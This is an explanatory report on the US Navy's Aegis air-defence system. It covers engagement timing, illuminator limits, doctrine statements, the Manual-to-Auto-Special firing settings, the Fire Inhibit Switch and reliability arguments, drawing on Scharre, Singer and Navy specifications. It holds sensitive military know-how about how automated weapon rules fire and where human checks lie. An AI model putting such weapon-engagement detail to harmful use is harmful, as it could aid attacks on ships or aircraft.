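Suppose the radar needs 5 seconds to form a firm track, the crew needs 15 seconds to decide, and evaluating the result takes another 5. The ship fires 20 seconds after the missile appears, and the interceptor reaches the missile about 14 kilometers away. If it misses, a second interceptor can reach the missile about 9 kilometers away, just outside the captain's 8-kilometer limit. If the crew needs 30 seconds to decide, the first interception takes place about 11 kilometers away, and the second would take place less than 7 kilometers away, inside the limit, so the captain has only one chance to intercept the missile in time.

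### Twelve missiles at once

In the earlier example of a twelve-missile raid, the older ship's two illuminators limited it to six shots in 120 seconds. An Aegis cruiser has four illuminators. If each shot needs one for 8 seconds, the number is

4 × (120 ÷ 8) = 60

or five for every incoming missile. If each shot has a 70 percent chance of hitting and they are all independent, the ship has a 97 percent chance of stopping all twelve. A destroyer with three illuminators could support 45 shots. These numbers are upper limits, because the ship's structure can block an illuminator's view in some directions, and because the ship must evaluate one salvo before firing the next at the same target.

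Sixty shots in 120 seconds is one every 2 seconds. At the 15 seconds that Prengaman and colleagues allow for a manual decision, an officer who decides on one target at a time can get through only

120 ÷ 15 = 8

of them. Four of the twelve missiles never get a decision at all. If the ship fires two interceptors at each of the other eight, it uses 16 of its 60 possible shots and stops about seven missiles. Nearly five get through.

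The same officer on the older ship could also have made eight decisions, but the illuminators could support only six shots, so deciding faster would not have helped. On the Aegis ship, a faster way of deciding could save the ship, but two more illuminators would make no difference.

If twelve tracks appear together, all heading toward the ship at the same speed, the officer may be able to give a single order for the whole group instead of deciding on each missile separately. A second officer could also take half the targets. But an officer who approves a group has less time to notice that one track is different from the others, and two officers have to make sure they do not both choose the same missile. Alternatively, the crew can let the computer fire according to rules they have written beforehand.

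That makes errors in the tracks more dangerous. Prengaman and colleagues, who designed an automated defense for ships without Aegis, distinguished several kinds. A track may come from clutter or jamming, with no real object behind it. It may duplicate a real threat, which is common when several sensors feed one system. Or it may be a real aircraft that is not a threat. They thought the system should need more certainty for actions that could do more harm, so it might turn an illuminator toward a doubtful track but not launch a missile at it. They also warned that firing at things that do not exist would quickly make commanders lose confidence in the system and perhaps stop using the automatic modes.

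### Finding faults and working around them

The Operational Readiness Test System tests the other parts of Aegis. According to *AN/SPY-1 Radar System*, it measures voltages, power and phase with instruments built into the equipment. When something fails, it finds the faulty part and shows operators the most serious effect on the whole system. Operators can also use it to run their own tests and load programs into the other Aegis computers.

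If there is a backup, the system switches to it automatically. Suppose a system has ten parts that must all work, and each is available 99 percent of the time. All ten are working only about 90 percent of the time. If each part has a backup that fails independently and takes over at once, the figure rises to 99.9 percent. APL simulated the proposed system in the 1960s, varying the reliability of the equipment, the number of backups and the time needed to replace a broken part. It found that the design could meet the Navy's strict requirements.

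The radar transmitter combines the output of many small amplifier tubes, so the failure of one does not put it out of action. Irzinski reports that the designers compared this arrangement with versions that had fewer tubes, and chose it partly because it would keep working under "casualty conditions", the naval term for equipment failure or damage. Keeping the tubes' pulses in step was difficult, so APL built special equipment to test them.

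Losing some of the tubes shortens the radar's range only slightly. Range depends on the fourth root of power, so losing a quarter of the power reduces range by about 7 percent. Against the low missile in the example, the loss might make almost no difference, because the horizon already limits the range. Losing a whole panel is much more serious because it leaves a gap in the ship's radar coverage, and software cannot make a panel on the opposite side cover it.

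These tests are good at finding broken equipment, but they cannot show that the crew has misidentified an airliner, because the equipment may all be working correctly when that happens.

### New radars and interceptors

The U.S. Navy calls each numbered generation of Aegis hardware and software a baseline. Ships with different baselines can look nearly identical but have quite different abilities. The Navy introduced the SPY-1B radar on the cruiser Princeton and more powerful computers on the cruiser Chosin. The destroyer Michael Murphy, which entered service in 2012, has a version of Baseline 7 that uses commercially developed processors and displays. The destroyer Jack H. Lucas is the first ship with Baseline 10, which works with the new SPY-6 radar.

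Like SPY-1, SPY-6 steers its beams by changing the phase, but it generates radio power in many small solid-state modules behind each panel instead of in central transmitters with tubes. The version on the newest destroyers is about 30 times as sensitive as SPY-1, so it can detect an object that reflects half as much at about twice the distance. Doubling the range takes 16 times the sensitivity, because the strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, and halving the reflection raises that to 32 times. The added sensitivity makes a big difference against ballistic missiles and distant aircraft, but it helps far less against the low missile in the example, because the horizon limits how far away the radar can detect it.

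Few ships have the new radar so far. In July, two commissioned ships had it, and it was installed on 11 others still in testing, according to the maker's announcement in Seapower Magazine's *Raytheon awarded $1.8B production and sustainment contract for SPY-6 family of radars* (2026). The maker expected more than 50 ships to have it over the next decade, though not all of these are Aegis ships.

Older destroyers are to get a smaller version, the SPY-6(V)4, with 24 building blocks in each panel instead of 37. Raytheon has installed the first panel at a Navy test site at Wallops, according to Naval Today's *Raytheon installs SPY-6(V)4 radar at Wallops ahead of DDG upgrade* (2026). The destroyer Pinckney is the first ship to receive the radar. Johnston (2026), in *First U.S. Navy Destroyer Enters Phase Two of DDG MOD 2.0 Modernization*, reports that the shipyard should finish in September 2028.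 Pinckney had already received new electronic warfare equipment in an earlier modernization period. On later ships, starting with the destroyer Sterett, the Navy plans to do both upgrades in a single shipyard visit so that the ships spend less time out of service.

Newer interceptors have changed the last part of the engagement more than changes to the radar have. The SM-6 carries its own radar transmitter as well as a receiver. The ship still guides it by radio for most of the flight, but the missile can then find the target without an SPG-62. In the twelve-missile raid, a ship firing only SM-6s would not be limited by its illuminators, but the officer who needs 15 seconds for each target would still deal with only eight of the twelve.

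### Separating the software from the computers

For most of Aegis's history, engineers wrote its software for particular military computers, so installing a new version could mean opening up the ship to replace them. Eckstein (2023) reports in *How the US Navy is creating the ‘nirvana of one combat system’* that the Navy has been working to separate the software from the hardware. One way is virtualization, in which a program runs on a simulated computer inside ordinary servers, so the servers can change without changes to the program.

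The Navy first tried a virtualized Aegis on the cruiser Monterey, where it had no connection to the weapons. About three years later, the destroyer Winston S. Churchill had one that controlled all the ship's sensors and weapons. It became the first ship to shoot down an air target with a fully virtualized Aegis, according to NAVSEA's *Virtualized Combat System Completes Critical Navy First* (2024). That test, part of the ship's qualification trials, shows that the system can complete an engagement, but not how it would cope with a large raid or battle damage.

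The Navy's longer-term goal is the Integrated Combat System, a common set of software for all its surface ships, including those that do not have Aegis now. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in May that it had delivered BL9.C3.0, the first version of Aegis designed for this system. It has a redesigned display component and the groundwork for containers, which are software packages that engineers can replace separately. The company says updates will now follow every six months.

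The Navy also hopes to use artificial intelligence. Watermolen writes that AI and machine learning now speed up radar processing and help separate possible threats, especially small drones, from background noise. Watermolen does not identify the ships or software versions with these features or give test results, so it is hard to tell how much crews use them.

Faster updates would help when an enemy starts using a new kind of drone or missile, but they also require more testing. The Navy's engineers test first with simulations on desktop computers, then at sites on land and finally at sea. Nicholas Fronzo, who directs the Aegis program at the Navy's Dahlgren laboratory, told Watermolen that the engineers inform the fleet about any defects they find, so that operators can "prepare and work around them." With a new version every six months, crews may have to learn a new list of defects each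 time.

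## Doctrine statements and the engagement modes from manual to automatic

In the twelve-missile raid, an officer who needed 15 seconds for each decision had time to decide on only eight of the missiles. The crew can handle the other four with doctrine statements, which are rules they write beforehand for the computer to follow.

### What a doctrine statement contains

On an Aegis ship, a doctrine statement is a list of conditions joined to an action, which C&D carries out for any track that meets all the conditions. This sense of "doctrine" is much narrower than the one in most military writing, where the word means broad principles for fighting. According to *Fire Control Systems*, doctrine statements "define automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions." The conditions can include a track's identity, speed, altitude, distance and bearing (its direction from the ship).

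In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018), who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes doctrine statements as essentially programs. He compares Aegis with the Army's Patriot missile system as it was in 2003. Patriot crews could choose among a handful of modes whose rules designers had written years earlier, while Aegis crews write their own rules. The Navy's specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, therefore requires the manuals to cover how people can enter doctrine to "adjust and select automated system reactions." The manuals must also give officers the technical information they need to develop doctrine, but generally may not recommend how to use the system in battle.

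Some doctrine statements are rules for identifying tracks, and others are rules for engaging them. C&D holds both kinds, according to Young's master's project, *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (1992). An identification rule might change a track's label from "unknown" to "hostile" if the track is flying toward the ship at more than 150 meters per second and hasn't given the encrypted IFF reply. An engagement rule might then order a missile launch against hostile tracks within a certain distance.

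The engagement rule depends on the identification rule because one of its conditions is the label that the identification rule assigns. If the crew loosens the identification rule, the ship may engage more objects even if the engagement rule has not changed.

The action can also be something other than a missile launch. The Ship Self-Defense System, which does a similar job on ships without Aegis, can recommend a response to its operators. In automatic mode, it can also fire weapons, jam enemy radars and release chaff or a decoy by itself, according to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, part of a Navy training manual.

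### Two rules and four tracks

The Navy does not publish the doctrine statements its ships use, so the two that follow are invented.

Under the aircraft rule, the system prepares to engage any hostile track that is heading toward the ship and within 60 kilometers, but it does not fire until a person orders the shot.

Under the missile rule, Aegis fires at any track that is not friendly, is heading toward the ship, is within 30 kilometers, and is flying below 100 meters at more than 250 meters per second.

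Suppose that four tracks appear, all heading toward the ship.

| Track | Identity | Altitude | Speed | Distance | Aircraft rule | Missile rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner climbing after takeoff | Unknown | 3,000 m | 180 m/s | 40 km | No match | No match |
| Enemy fighter | Hostile | 6,000 m | 240 m/s | 50 km | Match | No match |
| Sea-skimming missile | Unknown | 5 m | 300 m/s | 25 km | No match | Match |
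| Enemy strike aircraft flying low | Hostile | 60 m | 280 m/s | 25 km | Match | Match |

The computer does nothing about the airliner. It prepares a shot at the fighter and waits, and it fires at the missile.

The airliner doesn't match the missile rule because it is too high, too slow and too far away. Even if it comes closer, its altitude and speed rule it out. But only its identity keeps it from matching the aircraft rule. If someone mistakenly labels it hostile, the computer will prepare to shoot it down, and the person who has to order the shot will see a hostile track on the screen.

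Under the identification rule from the earlier example, C&D would automatically make the same mistake and label the airliner hostile, because it cannot give the encrypted reply and is flying toward the ship at more than 150 meters per second. The airliner would then match the aircraft rule. If the crew had also changed that rule to fire without waiting, the two rules together would cause the ship to shoot down the airliner, even though each might have looked sensible to the officer who wrote it.

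The low-flying strike aircraft meets both engagement rules, so the computer should wait for a person under the aircraft rule but fire under the missile rule. Public sources do not explain which rule C&D follows in such a case, and either choice causes problems.

If the more cautious rule takes priority, a person decides whether to fire at the strike aircraft, as the captain presumably wanted. But the sea-skimming missile also meets both rules as soon as someone labels it hostile. The computer would then stop and wait for an order, so correctly identifying the missile would delay the ship's defense.

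If the more automatic rule takes priority, the ship fires at the missile at once. It also fires at the strike aircraft without a human order, even though the captain wrote the aircraft rule so that a person would decide.

The captain could remove the overlap by limiting the aircraft rule to tracks above 100 meters. Only the missile rule would then apply to the strike aircraft, so the ship would still fire automatically. Altitude and speed are not enough to distinguish a low, fast aircraft from a missile. The rule would need other evidence, such as radar emissions that the ship's electronic warfare equipment can recognize.

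Crews worry about this. Captain Galluch, a former commander of the destroyer Ramage, told Scharre that before using doctrine statements together, his crew tested them as a group and looked at "how they overlap each other."

Measurement errors create a further difficulty. If the radar's estimate of a target's angle above the horizon is wrong by an amount δ, measured in radians, the error in altitude at a distance R is approximately

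Δh = Rδ

An error of a tenth of a degree in the measured elevation angle makes the altitude wrong by about 44 meters at 25 kilometers, but only about 9 meters at 5 kilometers. At the longer range, an aircraft at 130 meters could appear to be at 86 meters and meet the missile rule. The person who writes the rule therefore has to leave a margin around each number. Lowering the limit to 50 meters would exclude more aircraft, but the ship might then not fire at a missile whose altitude the radar had overestimated.

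### The four settings

Scharre describes four engagement settings. In Manual, people carry out the engagement. The other three, Semi-Auto, Auto SM and Auto-Special, are kinds of doctrine statement, and each leaves more of the work to the computer than the one before.

In **Manual** mode, a person chooses a track and orders the ship to engage it. The computers still do most of the calculation. In the version of Aegis that Young studied, the captain could send an engagement order from a console, and the weapons control system then did the remaining calculations.

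In a manual engagement, people move the process from one step to the next, but they don't work from independent information. Young points out that the captain could order engagements based only on what the console displayed. That information came from C&D's database, except for anything typed in by hand.

In **Semi-Auto**, when a track matches the rule, C&D automatically prepares part of the firing solution (the choices and calculations needed to hit the target). People complete the solution and decide whether to fire.

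In **Auto SM**, the computer carries out more of the engagement than in Semi-Auto, but a person still decides whether to fire and must take an action before a missile leaves the ship. As Scharre notes, the name is misleading because "auto" suggests that the system fires automatically. Neither he nor the Navy's public training texts list the exact steps that Auto SM adds to Semi-Auto.

In **Auto-Special**, the computer fires at any track that matches the rule. A person can stop the engagement, but nobody has to approve it.

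These settings can be distinguished by what happens if the crew does nothing. Under the definitions in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), inaction stops the engagement when a person is in the loop and lets it continue when a person is on the loop.

| Setting | What the computer does | What people do | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the object and makes the calculations people ask for | Choose the target, take each step and order the shot | No launch |
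| Semi-Auto | Also prepares part of the firing solution | Complete the solution and order the shot | No launch |
| Auto SM | Also prepares more of the engagement | Order the shot | No launch |
| Auto-Special | Carries out the whole engagement and fires | Watch, and stop it if necessary | Launch |

People may fail to act, for example because they are busy with another target, disagree about what they are looking at or do not hear an order.

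Each rule has its own setting, so several settings can be active at once. Scharre gives the example of a ship using Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give less warning. The invented aircraft and missile rules work the same way. Crews can activate statements one at a time or in packages, on the authority of the captain or a tactical action officer (TAO) with written authorization. Because two tracks on the same screen may fall under different settings, an Aegis ship may not have a single mode when it fires. Its mode for a given target depends on which rule, if any, the target met.

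Sources disagree about whether a launch in Auto-Special counts as a human decision. Scharre argues that the captain's intent is still present because the captain approved the rule. Galluch told him that the goal is always to have "a conscious decision to fire a weapon." Young, however, listed operator approval before an engagement can occur as a requirement for the Navy's future combat systems. Auto-Special meets that requirement only if approving a rule counts as approving every shot the ship later fires under it.

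One reason to count approving a rule as approving the shots fired under it is that a captain can think about a rule for weeks, but about an approaching missile for only a few seconds. But the captain cannot foresee everything that will fit the rule's description. This problem is less serious when the description is narrow. Hardly any civilian aircraft will fly toward a warship below 100 meters at more than 250 meters per second, so approving a rule to fire at tracks that do comes fairly close to approving each shot. Approving a rule to fire at every unknown track that approaches the ship would be very different.

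### The Fire Inhibit Switch

No doctrine statement can launch a missile unless the Fire Inhibit Switch (FIS) allows it. Inserting the switch's key turns on a red light. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green, and the weapons are then ready to fire. If the light is red or the key is missing, the hardware keeps the ship's weapons from firing. Galluch told Scharre that in this state "there is no voltage that can be applied to light the wick."

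This makes the FIS a different kind of safeguard from the rules. If the crew writes a bad rule, or a software fault makes C&D order an engagement by mistake, the missile still cannot launch while the switch is red. However, the FIS does not help the crew decide whether a target is hostile, and a mistaken order can still launch a missile when the switch is green.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Weapon Posture 1*, a Navy training slide about ships' weapons in general, makes a similar distinction. In this posture, crews have installed the firing devices and may set the fire control system to track and engage automatically, but according to the slide's notes, the ship cannot fire until operators take further action.

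The Navy has other physical checks for weapons that leave more time to decide. In the early 1990s, according to Young, an officer had to turn a firing key to launch a Harpoon anti-ship missile. For the anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, the captain had to sign a paper copy of the plan. A sea-skimming missile reaches the ship in 84 seconds, which is too little time to get a captain's signature.

Crews also use the FIS for testing. When a ship arrives in its operating area, the crew activates its doctrine statements with the switch red and watches whether anything in the local traffic would make the ship fire. This is a sensible test, since a rule that works well in the open Pacific may match ordinary aircraft somewhere else. But a short test can easily miss a rare mistake. Suppose the traffic produces a false match once every 20 days on average, at random times. The chance that a test of three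 days will not find one is

e^(−3/20) ≈ 0.86

or 86 percent. A clean test is good evidence against a rule that would fire at something every day, and much weaker evidence about an aircraft that passes once a month.

The switch also complicates the distinction between in the loop and on the loop. If Auto-Special is active and the switch is red, nothing launches until a person turns the key, so that person is in the loop, at least for the first shot. Once the switch is green, the ship can fire at every track that matches the rule, and the same person is on the loop. Turning the key enables the ship's weapons in general, so it is a much less specific decision than ordering a shot at one track.

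### The demonstration at Dahlgren

Scharre watched a crew use the four settings at the Navy's Aegis simulation center in Dahlgren, Virginia. Galluch played the ship's captain, and sailors qualified on Aegis sat at the same terminals they would use at sea. The Navy let Scharre describe what he saw but not record the exact words of the crew's commands.

They began in Manual. A simulated track appeared on the screen and Galluch ordered the sailors to target it. Three of them worked out the firing solution, reporting each step as they finished it. Galluch then had the TAO turn the FIS key to green and gave the order to fire. A sailor pressed the button and called out that the missile was away. By Scharre's watch, the whole process, including identifying the threat and deciding to shoot, had taken well under a minute. The TAO turned the key back to red right after the launch.

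Next, Galluch ordered the crew to activate a Semi-Auto doctrine statement, and a new track appeared. C&D prepared part of the solution, which cut the time to fire by more than half. The crew turned the key to red again, activated Auto SM, brought up another track, turned the key to green and fired. Scharre does not give the time to fire for this shot.

For the Auto-Special shot, Scharre expected the sailors to have nothing to do. He then noticed that the key was still at red, so the ship could not fire even though the doctrine statement was active and the track was on the screen. Galluch ordered the key to green, and after what Scharre calls "only a handful of heartbeats" a sailor announced that the missiles were away. The TAO immediately turned the key back to red.

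Finally, the crew repeated the Auto-Special shot, and this time Galluch ordered them to abort the missile after launch. They pressed a button, and a few seconds later the simulated missile disappeared from the radar display, destroyed in flight.

Scharre concluded that the crew did not trust the automation and that this distrust was intended. They respected the automation and thought it was useful for some things, but they kept a hand on the key. That fairly describes what he saw. It is harder to say how the same crew would behave in a battle, because when he watched them they knew a target was coming, faced only one at a time, and did not have to work out whether it might be an airliner.

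The times are also hard to compare. Scharre timed the whole engagement in Manual, including the work on the firing solution, but in Auto-Special he counted from when the key turned green. The track was already on the screen by then, and C&D may have already done some of its work.

Even rough times are useful when compared with the time available against the sea-skimming missile from the earlier examples. The ship has to launch within 47 seconds of the missile's appearance to hit it 8 kilometers away. If the radar takes 5 seconds to form a firm track, the crew has 42 seconds to launch. A manual shot in "well under a minute" could perhaps mean 35 seconds, which is fast enough, or 50, which is too slow. A Semi-Auto shot in less than half the time would be fast enough in either case, so one slow missile is a weak reason to use Auto-Special.

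A missile flying at 900 meters per second is a much stronger reason. It passes the 8-kilometer mark about 19 seconds after coming over the horizon, and the interceptor needs 10 of those seconds to get there. The radar uses another 5 to form the track, which leaves the crew and the computer about 4 seconds for everything else. Semi-Auto would probably be too slow. Auto-Special might be fast enough, but only if the key was already green or someone turned it at once. The crew at Dahlgren kept the key at red until they wanted to shoot. That is a good precaution when there is time for it, but against this missile it could use up most of the time that Auto-Special saves.

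The abort button has a time limit too. Suppose the ship fires at the airliner in the table by mistake, and the crew needs 15 seconds to realize this and another 5 to destroy the interceptor. The interceptor flies at 800 meters per second and the airliner at 180, so they approach each other at 980. In 20 seconds they close a distance of

20 × 980 = 19,600 meters

The crew has time to save an airliner that was 40 kilometers away at launch, but the interceptor reaches one that was 10 kilometers away in about 10 seconds, before anyone has realized the mistake.

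### Singer's list and the Casualty mode

Nine years before Scharre's book, the political scientist Peter W. Singer published a different list of Aegis modes. Singer (2009), in *In the Loop?*, drew on several years of research for a book about robots in war. He also counted four modes:

- Semi-Automatic, in which people work with the system to judge when and at what to shoot.
- Automatic Special, in which people set priorities, such as destroying bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out.
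- Automatic, in which operators receive information but the system works without them.
- Casualty, in which the system "does what it calculates is best to keep the ship from being hit."

Singer's and Scharre's lists of modes overlap less than the mode names suggest. Singer lists no manual mode and nothing that clearly corresponds to Auto SM. His Automatic mode is a better match for Scharre's Auto-Special than his similarly named Automatic Special, because both let the system carry out an engagement without a person. Singer does not explain whether a person has to approve each shot in Automatic Special.

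The important difference between Singer's account and Scharre's is the Casualty mode. In Auto-Special, the ship fires only at tracks that meet conditions the crew has written. In the Casualty mode, as Singer describes it, the computer would choose how to save the ship, and he mentions no such conditions. If this mode exists, an Aegis captain can give the computer far more authority than Scharre's account suggests.

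In Navy documents, however, "casualty" can mean equipment failure or damage, as it did for SPY-1's designers. In 2017 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported that an Aegis test planned for the destroyer John Finn did not succeed because of a target failure and a "test ship system casualty."

"Casualty" has the same meaning in descriptions of how crews operate weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gunnery Officer*, the crew of a ship with the SPY-1D radar normally controls its gun from one console but can use other consoles in "casualty configurations." In this example, the crew responds to a casualty by using backup equipment and does not give the computer any extra authority to fire.

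*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* is the most helpful document, although it covers Navy combat systems in general. It requires each ship's manual to explain how the system assigns weapons to threats, and it names four topics: manual assignment, semiautomatic assignment, automatic assignment, and assignment "under casualty conditions." Someone who saw those four headings without knowing the naval meaning of "casualty" could easily mistake them for four modes. This may be how the Casualty mode got into Singer's list, but it is only a guess, since he gives no source.

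The specification distinguishes modes from casualties more clearly in its requirements for electronic warfare. The manual must first describe how the system performs in manual mode with everything working, then explain how various changes affect that performance. The changes include "automatic or semiautomatic mode" and, as a separate item, "combat system casualties", along with bad weather and a smaller crew. A ship can therefore have a casualty in any mode.

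A mode in which a badly damaged Aegis ship takes over its own defense might also fail in practice, because the damage could disable the computer the ship needs. Young explains that in the Aegis of the early 1990s, the ship could not carry out an air defense engagement if C&D and all its backups failed, even though other computers guided the missiles. This is one kind of damage in one generation of the system, and it does not rule out automatic operation after lesser failures. But losing C&D would leave the ship with less automation, so crews would want backups.

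Scharre's list is more reliable than Singer's. Scharre names the officer who explained the settings to him, and he watched a crew use each of them. Singer's article gives no source for his list, and his most surprising mode shares its name with a common Navy term for broken equipment.

Singer could still be partly right. A captain could write an Auto-Special rule to fire at anything unidentified that approaches the ship quickly. With that rule active, Aegis would behave much like Singer's Casualty mode, though the crew would still have written the conditions. Singer also writes that people can override Aegis in any mode, which fits what Scharre saw of the key and the abort button. Aegis has changed greatly since 1983, so an early baseline might have had a mode that later ones lack. Scharre could describe only what the Navy chose to show him, and not finding such a mode in public documents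 doesn't prove that it never existed.

The Navy's specification for each ship's own manual requires chapter 12 to describe the manual, semiautomatic and automatic ways of assigning weapons, the reaction times, the recommendations the computer makes to operators, and the limits of all of these. The chapter should therefore explain what Auto SM adds to Semi-Auto, and perhaps which rule C&D follows when a track meets the conditions of two. The chapter itself is not publicly available, although the specification is.

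## How a captain chooses the level of automation

An Aegis captain does most of the work of choosing a setting before the ship leaves port. Captain Pete Galluch, who then ran the Navy's Aegis training center, explained the process to Scharre.

### Writing the rules before deployment

Months before a deployment, the ship's doctrine review board starts to draft doctrine statements. Its members are the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work with Aegis. They consider the expected missions, intelligence about likely threats and information about the region, and make recommendations to the captain, who approves the final set of statements. A destroyer going to the Persian Gulf may need different rules from one going to the western Pacific, because Iranian and Chinese missiles differ.

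Montgomery (2019), a Navy commander at the Naval War College, writes in *Trust in the Machine* that crews should also update the rules whenever the ship moves to a new region. Montgomery adds that some doctrine statements set which sectors the radar concentrates on. If an attack comes from a different sector, the ship may lose time before any engagement rule applies.

The crew then tests the rules in the operating area with the Fire Inhibit Switch on red. If a scheduled airliner matches a rule, the crew can narrow that rule before anyone turns the key to green.

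### Who may activate a rule

Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine. The captain can delegate this power to the tactical action officer (TAO), but must do so in writing, as part of the ship's official orders.

The written order is most useful when the captain is away from the combat information center. A captain asleep two minutes away cannot get there in time to activate anything against a missile that arrives in 84 seconds. The disadvantage is that a less experienced officer then makes the choice. Galluch, for example, had served for 18 years, including on three other Aegis ships, before he took command of the destroyer Ramage.

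Many in the Navy would rather not delegate the decision to fire at all. The people Montgomery interviewed, who had operated combat systems on Aegis ships, saw that decision as part of command and thought a person, specifically the captain, should always make it. According to Montgomery, the Navy normally has a person take a deliberate step before firing, although the system can work without one.

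### Why Galluch sailed with no weapons doctrine active

Crews sort their doctrine statements into non-saturation doctrine, for situations in which people have time to examine each threat, and saturation doctrine, for raids that could overwhelm them. Auto-Special is most useful in these raids. For a situation he called "kill or be killed," Galluch combined his saturation statements into a package that the crew could activate with one button.

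For most of a deployment, he used neither group. He told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for "months at a time with no active doctrine", provided that the rules were tested and ready. His crew could launch a missile manually or activate a tested rule in seconds. Leaving the rules off therefore did little to weaken the ship's defense as long as he had some warning of an attack, and it kept the computer from firing by mistake. He was talking about weapons doctrine, so the ship's identification rules may have been active the whole time.

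Galluch thought manual control worked well against one or two missiles. He worried that the same ten or twelve people might miss a missile in a battle where they also had to direct fighters, launch a helicopter and fight off patrol boats while cruise missiles came in from several directions.

### Twelve missiles, one engagement at a time

The twelve-missile raid shows how quickly a crew can fall behind. Suppose the crew deals with one target at a time, and each engagement takes t seconds from choosing the target to launching an interceptor. In 120 seconds, the number of engagements is

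N = 120 ÷ t

Based on the demonstration at Dahlgren, a manual shot takes roughly 40 seconds, a Semi-Auto shot 20 and an Auto-Special shot 5. The average results below assume that each engagement uses one interceptor with a 70 percent chance of hitting.

| Time per engagement | Engagements | Missiles stopped | Missiles that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 3 | 2.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 seconds | 6 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
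| 10 seconds | 12 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| 5 seconds | 24 | 10.9 | 1.1 |

At 5 seconds, the ship can fire twice at every missile, which gives it a 32 percent chance of stopping all twelve. At 20 or 40 seconds it has no chance, because it never fires at some of them. Launching two interceptors on each order would hardly help the slowest crew, which would stop 2.7 missiles instead of 2.1 and still not fire at the other nine.

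A crew that could handle two targets at once would double the number of engagements. But in the battle Galluch described, the people who might form a second team would be busy with the fighters and patrol boats.

### The cost of a wrong shot

The faster crew saves time partly by not checking. Someone may notice in 40 seconds that a track is following an airline route, but probably not in 5.

The risk of a false match grows with air traffic. Suppose that one passing aircraft in 10,000 happens to match an Auto-Special rule. If 10 aircraft pass the ship each day, a false match would occur about once every 1,000 days. If 500 pass each day, one would occur about every 20 days.

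A captain can compare this danger with the danger of a raid. Let r be the chance in any hour that the rule fires at an innocent aircraft, and q the chance in any hour of a twelve-missile raid. To keep the example simple, assume that one hit destroys the ship, and that losing the ship is exactly as bad as shooting down an airliner. Auto-Special raises the ship's chance of surviving a raid from zero to 32 percent, so activating the rule is worthwhile if

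0.32q > r

In the busy area, r is 1 in 480, because 20 days is 480 hours. The captain should activate the rule only if q is greater than about 0.65 percent, which means the captain expects a raid at least every six days or so. In the quiet area, expecting one raid every 320 days would be enough.

Few captains in peacetime expect a large raid every week, so Galluch's habit makes sense. If intelligence then suggests a 50 percent chance of a raid within the hour, the captain should activate the rule at once, even in the busy area, because the risk of a false match during that hour is only about 0.2 percent.

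The example leaves out some of the harm a mistake could do in peacetime. Montgomery points out that an accidental shot by an American ship in the South China Sea could look like an attack on China and start a larger conflict. The example also assumes that false matches are as rare in a battle as on an ordinary day. They may be more common in a battle, because military and civilian aircraft may be flying close together and a nervous crew may label more of them hostile.

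### Scharre's case for high reliability

Scharre considers two theories about whether people can operate dangerous technology safely. Charles Perrow's normal accident theory is that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts can affect one another in ways that nobody predicted. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly causes another, and people have little time to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the failures that started the accident took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours to discover that another was stuck open.

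According to high-reliability theory, which is more optimistic, some organizations avoid nearly all accidents through thorough training, constant worry about failure and careful study of near misses. One example is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's inspection program, created after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. In 2003, an admiral told Congress that the Navy had never lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE.

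Scharre thinks Aegis crews have achieved something similar, mainly because they use automation to carry out the captain's intent. Experienced people write the rules for a particular deployment and then use them themselves. Crews of the Army's Patriot missile system could not do this in 2003. When a Patriot first shot down a friendly aircraft that year, a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training made the decision.

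He also argues that Aegis crews stay involved after they activate a rule by watching the system and controlling the firing key. When he wrote in 2018, Aegis ships had operated around the world for almost 30 years without another accident like the cruiser Vincennes's shootdown of an Iranian airliner.

### Testing the argument

A rule carries out the captain's intent only if the crew can predict what it will do in combination with the others. Montgomery reports that operators distrusted Aegis partly because they did not understand how doctrine statements interact. The paper cites one former air defense instructor for this, so it is thin evidence about the whole fleet. But the number of possible interactions does grow quickly. Twenty active statements form

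20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190

pairs, which a review board could check in a few months. They also form more than a million possible combinations, which it could not. Most of these do not matter, because many rules can never apply to the same track. Testing the whole package together, as Galluch's crew did, is a sensible way to find the ones that do, but it can reveal only the problems that the test tracks happen to trigger.

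Human involvement is a strong safeguard for most of a deployment. While the key is on red, people have as much time as they need to notice a mistake. During a saturation raid, the captain deliberately gives up that time because waiting for people to act would lose the ship. The system then becomes much more tightly coupled while its operators are busiest.

The accident record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A system that runs for n hours without an accident could still plausibly have an accident rate as high as about 3/n per hour, since at that rate it would have a 5 percent chance of getting through all n hours safely. If Aegis ships had spent a total of 300 hours with Auto-Special active and the key on green without a wrong shot, the true rate could still be one wrong shot every 100 hours. The Navy does not publish the number of hours, but if most captains behave like Galluch,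 it is small. So the good record may mostly reflect how seldom captains let the computer fire. The record also ended in 2024, when the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter.

The longer a system is active, the more chances it has to fire by mistake, as the Patriot's use in Iraq shows. More than 60 Patriot batteries took part in the 2003 invasion, and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions in its first phase. Scharre estimates that this created millions of possible encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a mistaken shot, the expected number of mistaken shots would be two. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F-18, for different reasons.

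John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army's three-year study of what had gone wrong. He told Scharre that Army crews trained in a "sham environment" that was too easy. The Army judged Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they had ready, so harder training could make a commander look worse. Hawley thought the Navy did better. It had spent a lot of money on training after the Vincennes accident, its leaders were terrified of another one, and its crews used Aegis every day at sea, where they could see how well they were doing.

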